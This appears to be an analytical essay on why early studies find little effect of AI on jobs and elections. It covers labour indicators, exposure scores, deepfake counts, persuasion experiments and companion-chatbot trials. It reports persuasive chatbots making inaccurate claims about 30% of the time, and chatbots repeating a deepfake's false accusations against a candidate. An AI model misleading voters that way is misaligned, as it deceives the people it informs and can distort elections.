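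Many heads of AI companies expect much shorter lags. Kapoor and colleagues cite these executives' predictions that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. Amodei has repeatedly argued that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind. Early adoption supports this view. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months. People can use it on computers they already own, whereas factory owners needed new buildings to get the most from electricity. If AI agents can take over whole jobs, employers may not need to redesign much.

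Fast adoption settles only the first part of this disagreement. Danish workers also adopted chatbots quickly, and two years later their pay had not measurably changed. The lag probably differs between kinds of work. An employer can hand routine customer enquiries to AI without changing much else, while a hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Dominski and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter of the decline among young workers, while computer and mathematical occupations account for only 2%, even though their exposure rose most.

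### Stating the lag in advance

Historical precedents can show that it is too early to be disappointed, but David and Wright warn that such precedents don't guarantee a surge. A forecast can't be tested if its defenders answer every null result with "wait longer", so they should say beforehand how long the wait should be.

In May 2025, Amodei forecast unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so the forecast has failed at one year but remains open until May 2030. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained…*). That forecast can be checked in July 2027, but McCrory did not define "noticeably", and if unemployment rises, economists will have to agree on how much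 of the rise AI caused.

A better forecast would also include the indicator, the comparison group and the effect's expected path over time. Someone who expects a 10% effect on pay with a midpoint in year 8 is predicting that a study as precise as the Danish one will find no effect in 2024, should begin to detect one around mid-2028 and will find one of about 5% by late 2030. If such a study still rules out effects above 2% in 2030, the forecast was wrong. People who expect AI to have little effect should likewise say what result, by what date, would change their minds.

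Null results should also lower confidence in a large effect, even when one could still appear later. Suppose four possibilities are equally likely: a 10% effect with its midpoint in year 3, in year 8 or in year 13, and no effect at all. A null result that excludes only the first raises the probability of no effect from 25% to 33%. If a later null result also excludes the second, that probability rises to 50%. It can be reasonable to keep waiting after both results, but with less confidence after the second that an effect will appear.

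A forecaster can also postpone the test by restarting the waiting period each time a new model is released. This is reasonable if the forecast was about a particular capability that has only just arrived. But if agents came into wide use in January 2026, a forecast that they will cut the employment of young customer service workers within two years of wide use has a deadline of January 2028, and the release of a better agent in 2027 shouldn't extend it.

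## Which indicators would move first?

A forecast with a deadline also has to name an indicator, because two teams can study similar people and reach opposite conclusions by measuring different things. In September 2026, Fairlie and Wu reported their null result on unemployment among recent American graduates. The same month, the Census Bureau released a working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), which found that among new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them had gone into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate doesn't capture the loss when a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop. The working paper's figures are also for the most exposed graduates, whereas Fairlie and Wu's main result is an average over all recent graduates.

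### What the occupational mix can show

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix with what Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* calls a dissimilarity index. The index measures how far the distribution of workers across occupations has moved since a starting date. If *s* is an occupation's share of total employment, then

dissimilarity = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |*s* now − *s* at the start|

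The formula halves the sum because a worker who moves from one occupation to another changes two shares. An invented economy with three occupations shows how it works:

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40% | 37% | 3 points |
| Sales | 25% | 24% | 1 point |
| Care work | 35% | 39% | 4 points |

The changes add up to 8 points, so the index is 4%. At least 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

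The Budget Lab compared changes in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's launch with changes after 1984 and 1996, which Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* gives as the start of the commercial computer and internet eras. The Yale researchers wrote for Brookings that the mix has changed marginally faster this time, but that it was already changing faster before ChatGPT. Their early-2026 update still found no acceleration. It also found that people from jobs highly exposed to AI were staying unemployed for as long as before, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*. The October 2026 analysis again showed no clear link between AI and employment.

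Computers eventually transformed office work, but the occupational mix showed little sign of it in the first few years. We would expect a similar pace now whether AI turns out to matter as much as computers did or much less, so the comparison offers limited reassurance. The result does count against a transformation that is already much faster than in either case.

The index also misses some changes. If every occupation loses 10% of its workers, no occupation's share changes and the index stays at zero. It stays at zero too if employers cut hiring evenly across occupations, if they replace 23-year-olds with 40-year-olds in the same occupation, or if accountants spend half their day on new tasks.

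Sampling error makes small shifts even harder to detect. The index adds up absolute changes, so positive and negative errors can't cancel out, and chance alone pushes it above zero. If a survey sampled 50,000 workers in each period, spread evenly over 500 occupations, the index would average about 5.6% even if nothing had changed. If 1% of workers then changed occupation, with half of the occupations shrinking slightly and the other half growing, the index would rise by only about 0.06 percentage points. Researchers can reduce this noise by pooling several months of data or using broader occupational categories, though broader categories hide more of the movement.

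### How a small group disappears in a total

Even a perfectly measured total can hide a large change in a small group. A 19% shortfall in a group that makes up 3% of employment lowers total employment by 0.19 × 3%, or 0.57%.

The 3% is realistic. In the payroll sample behind Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 19% figure, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of jobs in November 2022, and the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38.3%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, about 2.8% of all employees were both young and highly exposed. The 19% figure covers the two most exposed fifths, which accounted for 66% of jobs, so on the same assumption the group is closer to 4.9% of employment, and the loss is closer to 0.9% of employment. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over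 the same period, and it would be impossible to tell from that total alone that it might have grown by 7% without the loss.

Growth rates show the same dilution. Since November 2022, young workers' employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, a gap of 5.8 percentage points. For workers of all ages the gap is 0.9 points. If young workers are 7.4% of both groups, they contribute about 0.4 of those 0.9 points.

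### From tasks to pay

If AI reduces the demand for some workers, the indicators should respond in roughly this order: the tasks workers do, job advertisements, hiring, how quickly jobseekers find work, unemployment and pay. A firm that starts using AI changes what its staff do before it changes how many people it needs. It then advertises fewer jobs and hires fewer people. Jobseekers take longer to find work, which raises unemployment. Pay should move last, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff.

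There is good evidence that tasks change before headcounts. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues) reports that in an early Census Bureau survey, about 27% of firms using AI had replaced some worker tasks with it, but only about 5% had seen employment change as a result. Similarly, Danish workers reported new tasks while their hours and pay stayed the same.

Fixed exposure scores can't capture such changes. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, instead scored individual job advertisements. They sampled 9.4 million American advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They then used a language model to identify the tasks in each one and classify whether generative AI could substantially speed them up. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline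 came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs. Another 39.5% came from changes in the tasks listed for the same kind of job, and the rest came from the interaction of the two.

A fixed exposure score misses changes within an occupation. Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for carers, with 0.1, so the average is 0.35. Analysts then fall to 40% of advertisements, and employers rewrite the analyst jobs, lowering their exposure to 0.5. The average is now 0.26, a fall of 0.09. A researcher who still gives analysts a score of 0.6 would calculate an average of 0.30, a fall of only 0.05.

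The advertisements don't clearly show tasks changing before hiring, though. In Wang and colleagues' data, both shifts began at about the same time, in late 2023. Among senior jobs, the change in which jobs firms advertised accounted for 71% of the decline. If employers stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, hiring would change before tasks did. The tasks listed in advertisements could also change while the job stays the same, if employers have begun drafting advertisements with chatbots.

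Early indicators can be erratic too. In September 2026, the *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, put the gap in job advertisements between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at −29%, compared with −40% in July. The exposed occupations are very unlikely to have recovered that much in two months, so a government that had acted on the July figure alone might have been responding largely to noise.

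Pay comes last in this order, but the evidence for placing it there is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment so far has come mainly through employment, not base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment company Apollo, found the opposite. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations with high AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest, at 24.3%, among service workers. This is weak evidence that pay moves first, because low-paid service workers had unusually fast pay rises after the pandemic that were likely to fade with or without AI. Chen, Kane and colleagues found that exposed workers' pay had risen. New graduates' earnings can fall sooner, because a graduate who settles for a worse job earns less immediately.

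### Slower job-finding

A recent study tests the middle of the order in which indicators are expected to move. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published in November by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving or losing jobs at a faster pace.

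That is what the proposed order predicts for a labour market in which employers have cut hiring but not begun mass layoffs. It also helps explain why studies using similar data found no effect on unemployment. Unemployment settles at the level where the number of people losing jobs equals the number finding them:

unemployment rate = job-loss rate / (job-loss rate + job-finding rate)

The table applies this formula to invented monthly rates:

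| Workers who lose their job each month | Unemployed people who find one each month | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 32% | 3.0% |
| 1.0% | 24% | 4.0% |
| 0.8% | 25.6% | 3.0% |

In the second row, job-finding falls by a quarter and unemployment rises by a full point, roughly the smallest rise Massenkoff and McCrory thought they could detect. Most of the rise would come within six months, so unemployment follows job-finding fairly quickly. In the last row, job-finding falls by a fifth, but employers also lay off a fifth fewer people, so unemployment doesn't change. A study of the unemployment rate would report a null result, even though anyone who lost a job would find it harder to get another. This is a realistic possibility, because the American labour market has recently had both low hiring and low firing.

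Direct estimates of job-finding are less precise because they use only the unemployed part of the sample. If a survey reaches 12,500 exposed workers and 3% are unemployed, the estimate rests on 375 people. If 32% of them find work in a month, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points.

Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reached a similar conclusion from the household survey. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* found that people in highly exposed occupations have had the largest declines in job-finding since 2023. It also separated people who are almost always employed from people who want steady work but lose jobs more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly chance of finding a job fell by 13 percentage points for the first group and 2 points for the second. In the Great Recession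 the declines were 19 and 10 points, so the recent decline is unusually concentrated in the first group. But the economists measured from the highest month to the lowest, which makes any decline look larger.

Job-finding fell only modestly among new entrants to the labour force. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kaymak's finding about young workers, because some young workers, such as a 24-year-old who has lost a first job, are not new entrants.

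*Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), the Richmond economists' next article, provides a real example of dilution. Job-finding fell most among people with steady work histories in exposed occupations, but they account for at most a third of the overall decline because they make up a small share of the unemployed. Workers from less exposed occupations account for about half. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is driving the part of the decline that a weak economy can't explain. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that job-finding fell most in exposed occupations, because interest rates and earlier over-hiring also affected those occupations.

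Some of the change began before generative AI. Kaymak and Alexander Cline had already found that young graduates were losing their advantage over high-school graduates in finding work, according to Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*. Before 2000, recent graduates were unemployed for shorter periods.

If AI mainly slows job-finding, a monitor of job losses could miss the effect. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. New claims would stay flat if employers laid off no more people than before. The number of people continuing to claim would rise, but only until their benefits ran out.

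### Who counts as exposed?

The choice of exposure score can also change a result. *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag's study for the Economic Innovation Group, is one of the few to test several scores on the same data. Its main score comes from a survey of about 2,000 gig workers, who judged how various uses of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. By this score, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. The exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or switch to less exposed occupations.

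Eckhardt and Goldschlag then tried four more scores. With two of them, unemployment among the most exposed workers had risen relative to everyone else, by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Both scores rely on a language model's judgement of which tasks AI could speed up. The economists call the differences "really quite small", but the most exposed fifth of the American workforce is about 32 million people, so 0.3 points is nearly 100,000 more unemployed. Both results come from the same survey respondents, sorted in different ways, so they are not independent evidence.

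One of the scores that showed no such rise, created by Michael Webb, measures how closely an occupation's tasks match the text of AI patents. Borovičková and Macaluso used the same score and household survey and did find a difference in job-finding. They had about a year more data, but they also chose an indicator that should move earlier.

A score that poorly measures which occupations AI affects tends to produce null results. Suppose AI has cut employment by 4% in the occupations it affects, and the score puts a quarter of each group in the wrong one. Employment then falls by 3% in the "exposed" group and 1% in the comparison group, so the estimated effect is 2%, half the real one. Such errors are likely. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use, so a study based on exposure would count those clerks as affected, while one based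 on use would put them in the comparison group.

### Who counts as an adopter?

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) attributes much of the difference to what each survey counts. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but more than half of employees work at firms with at least 250. Large firms also adopt AI more often. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, 10% of firms have adopted AI, but 91% of employees work at a firm that has.

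The adoption rate affects how much a null result rules out. Suppose a study excludes any average fall in employment above 2%, and AI affects only adopters. The largest effect on adopters that the study leaves open is 2% divided by the adoption rate:

| Measure of adoption, late 2025 | Rate | Largest effect on adopters still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI daily in the past week | 12% | 17% |
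| Firms that use AI | 18% | 11% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | 5% |
| Workers employed at a firm that uses AI | 78% | 3% |

The share of firms is the wrong measure for judging an effect on total employment because it counts every firm equally, however many people it employs. But the 78% figure includes firms where a few people occasionally use a chatbot, so it may make the null result look more informative than it is.

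Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some business purpose as use it for production, the only use that the Census Bureau originally asked about. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses this ratio to estimate that about 34% of American firms were using AI in early 2025, when the official figure was 7%. The Census Bureau later broadened its question, but the official figure remained below that estimate, at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Several early papers took the low official rate as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, but that rate depended heavily on the original question's narrow wording.

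### Asking executives

Researchers can avoid exposure scores by asking managers what AI has done at their firms. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they argue that direct questions can separate AI from the many other shocks that affect employment. This works only if executives can estimate how many people they would have employed without AI, and the manager of a firm with 200 staff may not remember one vacancy that the firm never filled.

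In the largest such survey, Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on employment. They questioned nearly 6,000 people in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives have some incentive to exaggerate AI's role, since AI is a more flattering reason for layoffs than past over-hiring. That makes their reports of "no effect" more believable. But executives can't report jobs that AI destroyed at competitors, and the survey doesn't reach firms that have closed.

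The forecasts in the same survey are less reliable. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that American executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over the next three years, while American employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. The two groups can't both be right about the average firm. If the executives are right and their firms are typical, AI would remove about 1.9 million American jobs, but most of the studies so far could not detect a decline of 0.4% a year. Across the four countries, executives expect about two-thirds of the reduction to come from lower hiring, which is another reason to watch hiring before layoffs.

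### Searching until something moves

A researcher who checks enough indicators can usually find one that has moved. If AI had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would rise from 23% with five independent tests to 46% with 12. Testing 12 indicators with four exposure scores and two age groups makes 96 tests, of which about five would be significant by chance. Repeating the tests every month further increases the chance of a false positive.

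The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is causing explosive economic growth. As of May 2026, it rated the evidence as absent in seven, mild in three and strong in two. One of the two is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which was rising long before generative AI. The lab publishes all 12 indicators and concludes that they provide no decisive evidence of a transformation. This is the right way to report them, because a commentator could quote only the capital share to alarm readers, or only productivity growth, where the lab sees no change, to reassure them.

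Researchers can guard against false alarms by dividing the 5% error rate among the 12 indicators. Each estimate must then lie at least 2.87 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 standard errors to 3.7. Researchers who make this correction will therefore miss more real effects. They can avoid most of this loss of statistical power by naming one or two main indicators in advance.

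Predicting the order in advance gives a further check, because six indicators moving at random times would follow a given order only once in 720 cases. Some of the order would occur without AI, since slower job-finding raises unemployment whatever the cause. A rise in interest rates, for example, would also reduce job advertisements and hiring before it raised unemployment. Task content is more useful for distinguishing the effects of AI from those of interest rates, because higher rates give a firm a reason to hire fewer accountants but little reason to change what its accountants do.

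## What do the null findings on elections show?

Labour economists can compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones, but election researchers rarely have such a comparison because a fake video can reach every part of a country on the same day. Most null results on elections therefore come from counting known incidents and judging whether they mattered.

### Counting deepfakes in 2024

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in the magazine WIRED's database of known uses of AI to create political content in that year's elections worldwide. They judged whether each creator meant to deceive and, for the deceptive cases, estimated what similar content would have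 cost without AI.

In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed only to want better campaign material. The deceptive cases would each have cost a few hundred dollars at most to produce without AI. The best known was a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, its maker said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1. A voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. The News Literacy Project, which recorded misinformation about the American election, found fakes made without AI seven times as often as AI-generated content.

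The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, monitored elections as they happened. By May 2024 it had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, TechInformed reported. It counted 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes for the British general election and 11 for the European elections, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. In the United States it found more viral examples, including bot farms that posed as voters, but no evidence that they measurably affected the result, according to DIGIT.

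In written evidence to the British Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute gave two reasons for the lack of impact. There was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns* reports that the lead researcher, Sam Stockwell, was reassured by a "lack of evidence that AI has changed the course of an election result". That wording is accurate, but weaker than a finding that any effect was small.

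### The elections since then

In 2025, people misused AI in more varied ways. The Alan Turing Institute described financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and "data poisoning", which means planting false material so that chatbots will repeat it. The institute's later study of July 2024 to December 2025 found that such misuse had mostly confused voters rather than decided outcomes, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

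The American midterms of November 2026 were a much larger test. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project called the new figure "almost certainly" too low, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Republican campaigns produced the vast majority of the advertisements, according to Walker (2026), *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*. Republicans then lost races up and down the ballot. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. The usual reading of these results is the headline of Javaid (2026): *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

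The results rule out advertisements so powerful that they override everything else in a campaign, but not smaller effects. If Talarico would have won by four points without the deepfakes and they reduced his margin by one, he would still have won by three. Campaigns may also attack the opponents they fear most, in which case the candidates targeted by the most deepfakes would tend to be strong ones. The same selection problem arises when fast-growing firms adopt AI.

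The jump in spending also makes 2024 a poor guide to later elections. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that, to limit legal and reputational risks, political consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote their own side. If that restraint kept deceptive deepfakes rare in 2024, they could become more common once campaigns see rivals use them without being punished.

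### What a count leaves out

A count includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven made-up reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that real news outlets had published some of the stories. A researcher searching the news for obvious fakes could easily have missed all of them.

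Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's database may be missing many entries, but note that a list from the German Marshall Fund is of similar size, with 133 entries over a longer period. The overlap between two such lists can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose they covered the same period and had 39 cases in common. The Fund's list would then contain half of WIRED's 78 cases. If it also contained half of all cases, the true total would be 266, and 94 of them would be on neither list. This estimate would probably be too low, because both lists can include only cases that became public.

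On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An incident database would record one video, but not how many voters heard the accusation from a chatbot, because conversations with chatbots are mostly private.

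Counting deceptive uses of AI also misses honest persuasion. In Indonesia, AI-generated cartoons made Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likeable. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the cartoons as an example of AI softening a candidate's image instead of spreading false information, but the cartoons may still have won him votes.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how they affected the result, because nobody can hold the same election again without AI. Comparing individual polls is a poor substitute. In a close two-candidate race, a poll of 1,000 people measures the leader's margin with a standard error of about 3.2 points. Comparing one poll from before a deepfake spreads with one from afterwards raises the standard error to 4.5, so the minimum detectable effect is about 12.5 points. If the deepfake moved the margin by 3 points, this comparison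 would miss it about 90% of the time. Averaging many polls would reduce the error, but researchers would still have to separate the deepfake's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in the campaign that week.

### What one conversation can do

Randomised experiments provide the missing comparison group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it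 by 15.9 points.

A month after people talked with GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. If the 9.4-point average faded at the same rate, between 3.4 and 3.9 points would remain after a month. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

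People's views of well-known candidates are harder to change. In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side in three national elections. According to Scientific American, they recruited more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before elections in 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of this increase remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

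The effects were larger among voters who opposed the candidate the chatbot supported. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that the shift among opposition supporters reached about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

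Experiments can also produce uninformative null results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found shifts of 2.5–4 points, but no evidence that an interactive conversation was more persuasive than a single generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. If a message moves people by 3 points, a 41% advantage is only 1.2 points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

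AI has since become more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Its advantage over debaters who had also been coached disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a human.

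### From conversations to votes

These effects can be real without visibly changing an election result, because a conversation persuades only the people who have it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot by advertising on Meta's platforms and offering $1 to anyone who chatted with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73, or 0.9%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes nationwide.

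They also estimated that winning a vote would cost $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertising. That comparison is fragile because it assumes that chatbots work as well in real life as in a survey experiment, while video advertisements keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest guess among 12 experts. If the advertisements instead keep 14%, the experts' median guess, they would cost about $7 a vote.

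Suppose 5 million people vote in a state and the winner leads by 2 points, or 100,000 votes. This is close to Donald Trump's 1.7-point margin in Pennsylvania in 2024. According to Rand, about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention after talking to a chatbot. If each of them switched from one candidate to the other, every switch would change the margin by two votes:

change in margin = share of voters reached × share who switch × 2 × share of the effect that lasts

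In a Pew Research Center survey, 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. If one campaign could turn all of those conversations into persuasion, it would reach 400,000 voters and switch 16,000 of them, changing the margin by 32,000 votes, or 0.64 points. If the conversations took place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasted, the change would be 0.21 points. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of exposure:

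| Share of voters who have the conversation | Change in margin just afterwards | Change a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (response to the Meta advertisement) | 0.07 points | 0.02 points |
| 8% (used a chatbot for election information) | 0.64 points | 0.21 points |
| 25% | 2.0 points | 0.67 points |
| 50% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |

To erase the 2-point lead, a campaign would have to reach a quarter of all voters just before the election, or three-quarters of them a month earlier. A much smaller effort could decide an extremely close race, but the election result alone wouldn't show that it had.

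Opposing campaigns would cancel much of each other's effect. If one campaign reached 8% of voters and the other reached a different 6%, a total of 28,000 people would switch, but because they would switch in both directions, the margin would change by only 8,000 votes, or 0.16 percentage points.

### The case for scepticism

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that demand limits the effect of misinformation. People look for information that fits their worldview, so false stories mostly succeed with those who already agree and don't need a convincing fake. AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but the extra supply competes for the same limited attention. They add that people feared a wave of AI misinformation when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, before the 2020 American election, and when Meta released LLaMA in 2023, but that it never came.

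The Turing Institute's finding that deepfake audiences already agreed with the content supports this argument, as does the low response to the Meta advertisement. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also consider attention a critical bottleneck, since it is unclear whether people would have long political conversations with AI outside a paid survey.

The argument about demand is weaker for conversations. Kapoor and Narayanan think it is extremely hard to convince people of false information they disagree with. But the experiments mostly tested arguments, many of them accurate, and the effects were largest among opponents. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

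Kapoor and Narayanan also say their argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which voters have already heard plenty from both sides. Voters know much less about many local races and ballot measures. Lin and colleagues found effects that reached double digits when they tested a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Null results from presidential elections therefore provide little reassurance about less prominent votes.

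Voters' limited attention is a firmer constraint, but it may weaken. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Voters who ask a chatbot about an election also start the conversation themselves, without an advertisement.

### Slower changes

None of these studies was designed to detect a gradual loss of trust. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real. Politicians could then dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend". This could happen even if no deepfake ever changed a vote. A database of AI-generated content would not include a real video that viewers had wrongly dismissed.

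The studies also didn't track where people get political information over time, and even current estimates vary widely. Pew's 8% figure covers people who said they had used a chatbot for election information. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race, and twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. Many people who would answer "no" to Pew's question may therefore be reading AI-written election information.

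Most questions people ask chatbots about politics are factual, such as when an election takes place. Bode and Groome report on an audit in which chatbots answered most questions about voting procedures correctly about 92–95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If 8% of American adults, or about 21 million people, each asked one such question, between 1 million and 1.7 million would get a wrong answer. Some might miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place, which the persuasion experiments did not measure.

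Reliance on chatbots could also make opposing campaigns less likely to cancel each other out. If 30% of voters used the same chatbot and a slight political lean in its answers won over a net 0.5% of them, the margin would move by 0.3 points in the same direction at every election. Political groups already try to influence the answers chatbots give voters. The left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. The follow-ups in these experiments came four or five weeks after a conversation, so they can't show whether someone who uses the same chatbot for years gradually adopts the political lean of its answers.

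## Can short studies detect dependence and loss of skill?

Trials of companion chatbots have been about as short as the persuasion experiments. Earlier trials lasted three to five weeks, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). That may be long enough to detect a change in mood, but dependence is harder to detect.

Dependence means performing or coping worse without AI than before adopting it. It builds up with use, so it may not develop before a short trial ends. It also stays hidden while the AI is available. A programmer who has forgotten how to debug code looks as productive as ever until the coding assistant stops working. Outside trials, people choose how much they use AI, so the heaviest users may have been lonelier or less skilled to begin with.

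### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of emotional reliance on chatbots. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), for nine conditions in total. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

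The condition people were assigned to made little difference. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the engaging voice lowered emotional dependence by 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 scale (about 0.15 standard deviations) compared with text, and had no significant effect on time with other people. Personal conversations lowered dependence by 0.06 points compared with open-ended ones but raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a 1-to-4 scale.

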